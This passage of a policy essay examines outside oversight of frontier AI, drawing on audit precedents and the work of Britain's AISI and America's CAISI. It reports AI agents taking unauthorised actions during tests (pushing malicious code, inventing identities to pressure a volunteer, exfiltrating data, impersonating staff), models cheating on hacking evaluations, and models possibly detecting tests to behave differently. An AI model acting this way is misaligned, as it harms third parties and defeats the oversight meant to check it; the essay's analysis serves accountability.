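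Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned about half of 473 factories to it for two years and left the rest under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random, so no factory could shop for a lenient one.
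- A central fund, which the researchers had raised, paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, while the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for particles in their smoke. Independent rechecks found that only 41% did. The auditors had reported most readings as just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal, and the new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some firms audited factories under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives,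 not from hiring more honest people.

The factories also polluted less. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, the research centre behind the experiment, reports a 28% reduction. Nearly all of it came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think this is because the regulator acted mainly against extreme polluters. It threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in over 70% of cases where readings were more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where they were only slightly too high. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group also inflate the average effect, which roughly halves when the highest 1% of readings are capped.

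The experiment tested all the changes as a package, so it cannot show how much each contributed. However, reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped. Duflo and colleagues warned that higher pay would achieve little without rechecks, because auditors could keep the extra money or return some of it to the factory.

Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees in 2015. But by 2019 it had not introduced on-site rechecks, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), published by 3ie, which helped fund the study. The experiment's results therefore may not apply to the system Gujarat now runs. Two other states considered similar reforms and changed nothing.

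The common fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose for AI assessors would change who chooses and pays them, but the Gujarat results suggest that someone should also repeat a sample of their work. That would be harder for AI. Two technicians with the same instrument should get similar readings from one chimney, but AI evaluators have no agreed way to measure many risks. Gujarat also had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year. Random assignment offers less protection when only a handful of organisations are qualified, because a company will soon be assigned the same assessor again.

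Factories knew when the auditors were coming and could have switched on their filters just for that day, although the rechecks were unannounced. An AI model that recognises tests poses a similar problem, and a surprise recheck may not solve it because the model could recognise that too.

### Employees who act for the regulator: Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft manufacturers help certify their own aircraft. Some of a manufacturer's employees act on the agency's behalf, which saves public money and draws on people who understand the design. In 2011 the oil spill commission cited aviation's private engineering representatives, alongside INPO, as an example of industry self-policing.

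The FAA certified the first Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two 737 MAX aircraft then crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed faulty technical assumptions, secretive management at Boeing and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA", which it attributed to regulatory capture. One fault was that a single failed sensor could activate the aircraft's new flight-control software.

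The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure documented several cases in which Boeing employees acting for the FAA did not give the agency information that could have made the aircraft safer. One raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, Business Jet Traveler reported. Another agreed to let Boeing delay repairing a cockpit alert. The FAA later said that its safety regulations did not require the alert, but that it had to work on every aircraft because it was part of the approved design, according to the committee's *DeFazio, Larsen, and Stanton Seek Answers from FAA*.

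Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules. The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, replied that the aircraft "was compliant and not safe, and people died", as Good Morning America reported. An AI company could likewise comply fully with its own safety framework and still release a dangerous model.

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and they had the benefit of hindsight in judging decisions made years earlier. Two crashes do not show that delegation usually fails, and the staff noted that flying had become much safer over the previous two decades. Comparing Boeing with INPO offers a more specific lesson. Both relied on industry employees, but INPO's visiting peers judged another company's plant, while Boeing's representatives judged their own employer's product.

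The internal teams that AI companies have promised under the accord will be in a similar position to Boeing's representatives, but will have no agency like the FAA to report to. AI failures may also be less visible. Investigators had two wrecked aircraft within five months, whereas Anthropic took months to notice that its models had entered other organisations' systems.

### Publishing the results: toxic emissions and crash tests

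King and Lenox took their emissions data from the Toxics Release Inventory, which is probably the closest precedent for a monitor that only measures and publishes. Since 1987, American manufacturing plants that handle large quantities of listed chemicals have had to report their releases each year, though the Inventory itself sets no limit on them.

Over the decade King and Lenox studied, the chemical industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half. Publicity may have contributed, but every large plant had to report, so there were no similar non-reporting plants to compare them with. Environmental law was also changing, and plants supplied their own figures. The economists Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found more direct evidence in 1997: the companies whose share prices fell most when the first figures came out later cut emissions more than others in their industries. These companies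 may have cut more partly because they had more cheap improvements left to make.

In 2017, the regulator in the Indian state of Maharashtra began rating large polluters from one to five stars and publishing the ratings, in an experiment with a comparison group. J-PAL reports that early results suggest a public rating made the regulator more likely to send a plant a notice with legal force. This suggests that publication can put pressure on officials as well as companies, though it does not by itself show that the plants polluted less.

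The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety crash-tests cars and publishes the ratings. American car insurers fund it, and they save money when crashes injure fewer people, so their interests largely match the public's. In 2012 the institute added a test in which the front corner on the driver's side hits a barrier, and carmakers redesigned their vehicles to do better. In 2016 it ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned good ratings on the driver's side, and only one did as well. The ratings had changed how companies built cars, but some companies had mainly improved the side that the institute tested.

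AI developers can fit their models to published tests in the same way. The institute could respond by testing the other side of the car. An AI monitor can write new questions, but it would have to update its tests far more often than the institute. An AI test may be too easy within a year, which makes results harder to compare over time than chemical emissions, because a tonne of a given chemical is just as toxic ten years later. The institute can also buy any car on sale, whereas an AI monitor cannot buy a model that a company is still using only internally.

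### The conditions behind the successes

In his later article, King wrote that effective self-regulation draws on outside pressure, such as the threat of government regulation, and on clear and impartial evaluation, often by third parties. The other cases are broadly consistent with this and suggest some further conditions.

| Condition | Evidence | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bad results have consequences | Present in nuclear power and Gujarat; largely absent from Responsible Care | The EU can fine companies and restrict models; the White House accord has no penalties |
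| Someone else can repeat the measurement | Rechecks exposed false reports in Gujarat | Possible for many tests of released models; much harder for the risk of losing control of AI |
| Checkers do not depend on the company they check | Gujarat's new system; absent at Boeing | Companies under the accord hire their own auditors |
| One company's failure hurts the others | Nuclear power | Partly true, though a rival's failure can also bring new customers |
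| Serious failures are hard to miss | Aviation | True of some failures; companies found others months later |

The threat of consequences probably matters most to whether checking works. In nuclear power and Gujarat, the two cases where checking seems to have done the most good, a public agency could close the plant. INPO's inspectors came largely from the industry, so insiders can apparently be effective checkers if they have reason to fear a colleague's mistake and a regulator backs them. But only the Gujarat evidence comes from a completed experiment that measured both honesty and harm, and five industries are too few to show which conditions are essential.

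Judged by these conditions, the White House accord currently looks more like Responsible Care than like INPO. Its auditors could be more useful than the chemical industry's self-assessments, but they will be in much the same position as Gujarat's auditors under the old system. Pressure from insurers and government buyers might be enough to give a bad audit consequences without Congress creating a new regulator, provided that they were allowed to see the results.

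## Can public bodies see and measure enough?

Insurers and government buyers could also act on a public agency's test results if the agency could see the right models and measure them well. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI already try to do both.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) grew out of a taskforce that the British government launched in April 2023 with an initial £100 million. It now has over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By late 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems.

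### How AISI tests a model

AISI gets its access through voluntary agreements. By the end of 2025 it was working with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Cohere, according to its review of that year. Microsoft joined them in May 2026. In its first year, AISI concentrated on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*.

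AISI can switch off the filters that block dangerous requests, which lets it measure what the underlying model can do. The simplest tests are questions and small hacking challenges that a computer marks. AISI normally repeats each task 10 times, since a model may fail once and succeed the next. In harder tests, an AI agent has to break into a cyber range, a simulated computer network. Like Anthropic, AISI also has experts attack a model's safeguards and studies how much the model helps people.

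From 10 to 13 November 2026, AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range. AISI had spent five months building the range with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed the design, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberate weakness for the model to find. With its cyber safeguards off, the model broke in on all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. OpenAI released the model within about a week, and AISI published its results on 1 December.

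OpenAI had rated the model Critical for cyber capability, the highest level in its safety framework. AISI, a public body, checked that rating with a test OpenAI had not designed and concluded that the results supported it. But the public learned this only after the model was on sale.

### What the tests have found

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, covers two years of testing. The table gives the best models' results on four measures.

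| Measure | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking tasks suited to an apprentice | Just over 10% completed, early 2024 | 50% completed, 2025 |
| Software tasks that take an expert over an hour | Under 5% completed, late 2023 | Over 40% completed, mid-2025 |
| Simplified tests of whether a model can copy itself to other computers | 5% success, 2023 | 60% success, 2025 |
| Open-ended biology questions | 40% below PhD-level experts, 2022 | 60% above them, 2025 |

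The experts scored only 38% on the biology questions, so a model 60% better would score about 61%. AISI also asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a workable plan were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet. The plausible range for that figure is 2.8 to 7.9, and writing a plan is easier than carrying it out.

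AISI found ways round the safeguards of every system it tested. However, for some kinds of request, defeating one model's safeguards took experts 40 times as much effort as defeating those of a model released six months earlier. This suggests that developers can make misuse much harder when they try.

The trends report does not compare named models or developers, so a hospital could not use it to choose a product. But AISI names models in many of its shorter publications, and it published about 40 posts between January and late October 2026.

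These figures go out of date quickly. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. By May two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had substantially exceeded both trends. A policymaker who relied on the December report would have planned for much slower progress than AISI was measuring two months later.

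### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI also tracks how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones, which people can use only through services the developer controls. Defenders can use this time to repair their systems before anyone can download a model with the same abilities and remove its safeguards.

AISI measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by giving both the same tests, finding a leading closed model with a similar score to the open model's, and calculating the time between their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports this lag for two Chinese models.

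| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with a similar result | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cyber ranges | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |

AISI estimated that open models lagged closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured for open models released between January and September 2025. The lag shrank because open models improved even faster than closed models, which also improved quickly over the same period.

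Suppose a health ministry wants to know how long hospitals have to prepare for attackers with a model as good as GPT-6 Astra. That model, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, also broke into Zero Energy, and OpenAI had released it by 8 September 2026. If AISI's estimate of the lag still holds, an equally capable open model would appear between January and April 2027. The ministry could treat January as its deadline for the most urgent repairs and pay for them out of this year's budget. It could also repeat the calculation whenever AISI updates its estimate.

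The estimate is rough and rests on two open models and one type of risk. AISI warns that the estimate does not predict whether open models will match the recent jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The range results are weaker evidence than the short-task results because AISI has few ranges. On one range, DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model seven months older that was not among the best at hacking, so its lag there was probably longer than the headline figure. However, AISI did not tune its set-up to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

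A short lag can also mean a large difference in ability. If the length of tasks that closed models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a model 4 to 7 months behind can complete tasks about half to a third as long. The gap in June was probably wider, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were above that trend.

Price matters to attackers too. A long attempt on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Claude Opus 4.6, though each would be less likely to get far.

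### The American centre and other institutes

CAISI has agreements with five US developers. Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models the public had never seen, MeriTalk reported. This partly answers the worry that outsiders see only finished products.

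Under the newer agreements, CAISI can test models in classified settings and with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. Testers with access to classified intelligence can compare a model's abilities with what they know about real attackers, which few private evaluators could do.

The public sees much less of CAISI's work than of AISI's. In late 2024 the two bodies published joint tests of OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reports that in June 2026 officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they built a classified process. If the order was given, it did not end all publication, because CAISI has since published an assessment of GLM-5.2, which came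 out on 16 June. In July, CAISI and AISI also reported that another open-weight model, Kimi K3, trailed the leading American models at hacking. Both models are Chinese, as was the DeepSeek model CAISI assessed earlier. Americans may therefore learn more from their government about Chinese models than about the ones most of them use.

It makes sense to keep the details of a dangerous test secret, and AISI withholds them too. But when the conclusion is also secret, only officials with clearance can use it. Hospitals and insurers cannot act on it, and outside scientists cannot check it for mistakes.

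The British and American bodies belong to an international network with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. The network finished its first guide to good practice in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). AISI also gives away its testing software, so a small institute need not build everything itself, but the software does not give it early access to a model. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand access by law, but it also has to enforce rules on dozens of companies.

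### What limits outside testing

AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra lasted four days. The older GPT-6 Astra typically needed 42.6 hours to break into Zero Energy, so only two such attempts could run back to back in that time. Testers can run many attempts at once, but a short testing period leaves little time to repair a faulty test or investigate an unexpected result.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended company that AISI thought would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI wrote that ranges without defences would soon be too easy for comparing the strongest models. It replaced The Last Ones with a much harder range, Zero Energy, but two models solved it the first time AISI used it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete,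 AISI's chief executive. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a rapid advance since April.

If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months and a new range takes five months to build, that length will have about doubled by the time the range is ready, so AISI has to design tests for models that do not exist yet.

A test that every new model passes can still be informative. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra both broke into Zero Energy every time, but GPT-6.2 Astra typically took 15.4 hours and $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore attempt more than twice as many break-ins with the newer model. The scores cannot show how much better defended a network would have to be to keep either model out.

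Small testing budgets can make a model look weaker than it is. AISI warned in July that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive" (MLex, *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*, 2026). AISI's successful attempts on Zero Energy typically cost a few hundred dollars, so they might not show what a hostile state could do with millions.

Scores can be too high as well. In July AISI reported finding cheating in all its hacking evaluations, so testers have to check how a model reached an answer before they count it as a success. A model's behaviour in a test may also differ from its behaviour in use.

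Public testers also see only part of what AI companies do. CAISI has evaluated some unreleased models, but neither it nor AISI routinely monitors how companies use their models internally. Safety measures can also temporarily stop outside testing. After discovering its first three break-ins, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). This was a reasonable precaution, but it stopped outsiders from gathering evidence when they had most reason to want it. Companies can withdraw access for other reasons, and in September OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly planned to withhold new models from AISI.

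AISI's staff list shows that a government can build a capable team even though AI companies usually pay far more. Keeping that team is probably harder, because every year of experience at AISI makes a tester more valuable to those companies.

### The incident at AISI

In late July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI had set them a hacking challenge with open internet access and some of the models' safety filters turned off. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting it, but the volunteer refused. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 attempts at the challenge. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. AISI found no resulting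 harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

AISI noticed the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began, when its security team saw data leaving through an anonymity network. It stopped the tests within about an hour and published an account on 4 August. The alert came from general security monitoring, since nobody was watching the agents as they worked. An agent using an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer.

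AISI gave several causes. Some tasks contained errors that made them look impossible, which may have pushed the agents towards more extreme methods, though agents also misbehaved when the task was sound. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. AISI had also decided to allow internet access back when models were less capable, and had not reconsidered quickly enough.

AISI paused its most dangerous hacking tests. On 1 October it reported that it had made three changes and could resume most of its work, in AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026):

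- Agents get much more restricted access to the internet.
- AISI monitors tests as they run.
- It has reassessed how it designs its tests and the environments they run in.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, while AISI's most dangerous hacking tests were suspended. The pause delayed publication of the model's Zero Energy results until about twelve weeks after the release.

The incident weakens any claim that dangerous models are safer in public hands. AISI made much the same mistake as the companies and private evaluators. OpenAI reported that one of those evaluators, Irregular, accidentally connected a test to the internet, and an OpenAI model broke into a real website. In October, agents in another private company's tests probed the research group Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff, according to Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*. Good containment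 seems to matter more than who owns the laboratory, although nobody has published the figures needed to compare incident rates for each kind of tester.

The main purpose of public monitoring is to provide a second opinion, so the case for it does not depend on the monitor being safer than a company. But every organisation that runs powerful models without their filters is another place where an accident can happen, so a government that wants more testers should also pay for their security. AISI handled the aftermath fairly well. It found the problem in days, whereas Anthropic took months to find its own, and it said it would work with METR on an outside review.

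The incident also led AISI to build simulations of the same kind of attack. AISI reported on 28 September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in these simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### Which questions public bodies can answer

Public bodies can now compare AI models fairly well. They can determine whether a new model is better at hacking than the last one, roughly how fast models are improving, and whether open models are catching up. An imperfect test can still support these comparisons because its flaws usually affect both models in similar ways. Public bodies can also prove that a safeguard is weak, since one successful attack is enough.

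Public bodies cannot prove that a safeguard is strong or that a model is safe, because a better-funded or more inventive tester might find a weakness they missed. They also cannot say how often a model will misbehave outside a test. AISI wrote of its own incident that it could not yet say how likely such behaviour was in other settings.

Public bodies' knowledge of AI's effects on society is patchy. AISI found that over a third of people in Britain had used AI for emotional support or social interaction. It has also analysed 177,000 tools that AI agents use and run a pilot study of how much AI helps people at work. CAISSI is unlikely to produce similar figures because its official remit, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, concentrates on national security and international competition. Companies still hold the most detailed records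 of how people use their models.

With more money, public bodies could run larger tests and replace outdated ones sooner. The money would still not let them see what a company is doing with a model in training, because that requires access that neither AISI nor CAISI can demand. Even with both money and access, they could not estimate the chance that a model will turn against its developers, because researchers have not yet agreed how to measure it.

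## Can public monitors stay independent of companies and governments?

A public body that cannot demand access to a model has to stay on reasonable terms with whoever can grant that access. For AISI that means the developers, the British ministers it works for and, as it discovered in September 2026, officials in Washington. Any of them can influence what AISI tests and publishes without telling it what to conclude.

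Regulatory capture usually means an industry's influence over its regulators. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to get the regulation they want, partly because a company with a lot at stake lobbies harder than millions of citizens who each have little at stake. Capture can also happen without lobbying, when officials depend on companies for information, hope to work for them, or come to share their views. A monitor without regulatory powers has no rules to relax, so capture would affect smaller decisions, such as which models it skips, how long it waits before publishing, and whether it names the developer.

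### Pressure from companies

AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that giving it that power would require legislation. A developer that disliked a report could therefore withhold its next model, and it would not need to threaten to do so because AISI's staff can foresee the risk.

AISI has published unwelcome findings anyway. Its August account of the incident in its tests attributed most of the unauthorised actions to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic agreed that this was the most aggressive model tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because training had improved them or because they had detected that they were in a test. The second explanation would be much less reassuring. In late September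 AISI also published unflattering results for GPT-6 Astra, yet six weeks later OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6.2 Astra before release.

About a month after AISI's account appeared, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), the company had never bypassed the institute before. The US government's restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's models are a more likely explanation than retaliation, which the timing alone might suggest. But under a voluntary arrangement a company does not have to give a reason, so outsiders have to guess.

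OpenAI's continued cooperation is some evidence against crude retaliation. It is much weaker evidence against self-censorship by AISI's staff, because the public cannot see when they soften a sentence or decide not to run a test.

People also move between the institutes and the companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, oversaw its original testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and left in February 2025 (Insurance Journal, *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role*, 2025). She later joined Anthropic. Nothing suggests that she had favoured the company, but a compulsory wait between the two jobs would have made the question of favouritism less awkward. Experience inside a company can also produce well-informed critics. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming AISI's chief scientist. After leaving AISI, he told the Guardian that AI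 companies lacked the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026).

The British government has its own reasons to stay on good terms with developers. On the day it gave AISI its present name, it announced an agreement with Anthropic that included exploring how AI could improve public services. In July 2026 it moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, along with responsibility for AI strategy and public-sector adoption of AI, according to the government's *Machinery of Government changes*. A bad test result for a model the civil service had just adopted could embarrass the department that employs the testers.

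### New names and new missions

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a new team on criminal misuse and stated that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Kyle also said its work would not change. Both statements can be true if the institute was already doing little on bias, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

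The renaming still ruled out part of Whittlestone and Clark's 2021 proposal, which called for governments to test commercial products for bias. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) replied in effect that other programmes in his department covered bias. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, saw AISI's partnership with a defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military and security uses of AI.

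Kyle's letter also shows how much control a minister has over AISI. He wrote that he had told it to take a leading part in testing models from any source, open or closed. The instruction was sensible, coming a month after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model, but a minister with that power could presumably also tell AISI not to test a model.

The American body has changed more. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reported that he had recently said of AI models that "we're not going to regulate it". The center became CAISSI in 2026, when the administration changed its official term for AI.

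MeriTalk reported that by May 2026 the centre had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The changes could be as harmless as more classified hacking tests or as serious as new limits on publication, and only the text of the agreements would settle which. Some renegotiation was reasonable after two years of rapid progress. But a monitor's figures are less useful if the terms of measurement change with the government, because a model's ability to hack a hospital does not depend on who is in office.

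The centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department replaced Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, while he was still being brought in. An official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). The Washington Post reported that Burns had to leave after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director took over temporarily.

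A recent Anthropic employee would have had a conflict of interest in judging Anthropic and its rivals. But the administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic, which it had designated a supply chain risk earlier that year after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". A published rule on former employees that applied equally to every developer would have made it easier to tell whether the administration was concerned about the conflict of interest or held a grudge against the company.

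The administration then paused the centre's public reports in June 2026. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials behind the pause, according to the Wall Street Journal. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* adds that OpenAI had called for CAISI to be strengthened only a week earlier.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". In the letter, he praised the centre's work on the security flaws of Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

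Officials decided in August to keep the framework for reviewing frontier models private while they were planning a public event to promote it, according to Semafor. Some in the industry worried that companies that had not been briefed would not volunteer for reviews they knew little about.

### A tester that is also the industry's main contact

NIST describes CAISI as the industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and research on commercial AI. The same centre negotiates voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates whether their models could pose dangers such as helping people carry out cyberattacks or make chemical weapons. It must also represent American interests abroad, "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, and help ensure that the United States dominates international standards.

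Combining these jobs has advantages. A company that deals with one familiar office may share an unfinished model sooner, and engineers on both sides can fix a weakness without involving lawyers. CAISI needs companies' goodwill because it cannot compel them to cooperate.

If CAISI finds something seriously wrong with an American model, publishing the finding could help a foreign government justify the kind of rule that CAISI is supposed to oppose. It could also damage the relationships through which CAISI gets its next model. Its staff may resist both pressures, but their instructions do not specify which duty comes first. The remit is also lopsided, because it covers the dangerous capabilities of all models but mentions security vulnerabilities and hidden backdoors only in adversaries' systems.

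The United States has separated promoting an industry from regulating it before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress abolished it in 1974 and gave the safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A similar split for AI would leave the Commerce Department to help companies and give the testing to an office with no duty to promote them. Developers might voluntarily share less with that office, so it would probably need a legal right of access.

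### When Washington asked companies to bypass AISI

In the summer of 2026, the US government began to control who could use the strongest American models. It temporarily banned exports of an earlier version of Mythos because of concerns that users could get round its safeguards. By July, according to CNBC's sources, it was also deciding which organisations could join Anthropic's and OpenAI's restricted-access programmes, though the White House called participation voluntary. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as a shift of power from the companies to the government.

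Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations at the start of September. It wrote that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including international ones, as quickly as possible. AISI did not get the model, although it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the same week.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

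The stated reason was that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before its partners received the models. A senior official told Politico that the companies were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". AISI's test of GPT-6 Astra in early September is hard to reconcile with that claim, unless American agencies had already finished their own tests.

Anthropic appears to have complied. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) counted two occasions within a month when Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI. Both companies declined to comment, and it is unclear whether OpenAI withheld anything.

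On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. AISI could again test unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The administration, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the change, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

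Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. But AISI had been without Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's strongest model, since its release, so the gap for that model was more than five weeks.

The American reason had some merit, since a model that finds weaknesses in software is more dangerous while those weaknesses remain unfixed, and each additional tester is another place it could leak from. But asking an ally to wait can have almost the same effect as refusing. If American agencies used 26 of the 30 days that the June executive order allows them before a release, AISI would have four days left, the same number it spent on GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

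British law could solve only part of this problem. Parliament could require a developer to submit its model before selling it in Britain, but if the US government banned the export, the developer could not obey both governments and might leave the British market. Diplomacy worked in October, but it made AISI more dependent on the minister who had lobbied for it. Britain does not seem to have kept silent in return, since Narayan was preparing a speech for the following day to warn that AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves.

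### What audit and statistics offices do differently

Governments already fund some bodies that publicly criticize them. Britain's National Audit Office examines how departments spend public money and regularly reports that they have wasted it. Its independence is much better protected than AISI's.

| | National Audit Office | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Acts of Parliament | Part of the Cabinet Office, with no statute of its own |
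| Who chooses the head | The House of Commons, on a motion agreed between the prime minister and the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, by custom an opposition MP | The government |
| Who can dismiss the head | Both Houses of Parliament, during a single ten-year term | The government |
| Who examines the budget | A commission of MPs, which puts it to the Commons | The government, as part of its own spending |
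| Access to evidence | A legal right to see departments' documents | Agreements with developers |
| Who decides what to examine | The head | The institute, subject to ministers' instructions |

In return, the audit office may not question the merits of a policy's aims. It can report that a railway cost twice what ministers promised, but not that building a railway was the wrong aim. An AI monitor could accept a similar limit by publishing what a model can do and leaving others to decide whether a company may release it. Ministers might then find its independence easier to tolerate. The monitor's most important evidence belongs to private companies, so it would also need a right to obtain that evidence from them. The audit office mostly does not need such a right.

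Statistics offices are a good model for how public monitors could publish their findings. Britain's Office for National Statistics announces its release dates in advance, so people notice and ask why if a release is late. In 2017 it also stopped showing ministers its figures before publishing them.

The law could require an AI monitor to publish its main conclusions within, say, 30 days of a model's release. The developer would get a few days to correct factual errors and point out details that could help an attacker. The monitor would publish the developer's comments alongside its conclusions. The monitor could withhold dangerous details but would have to disclose that it had done so. Officials who wanted a pause like the one in June 2026 would then have to change the law openly or break it. The monitor's staff would also find it easier to resist pressure from a developer, because they would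 have no choice about publishing.

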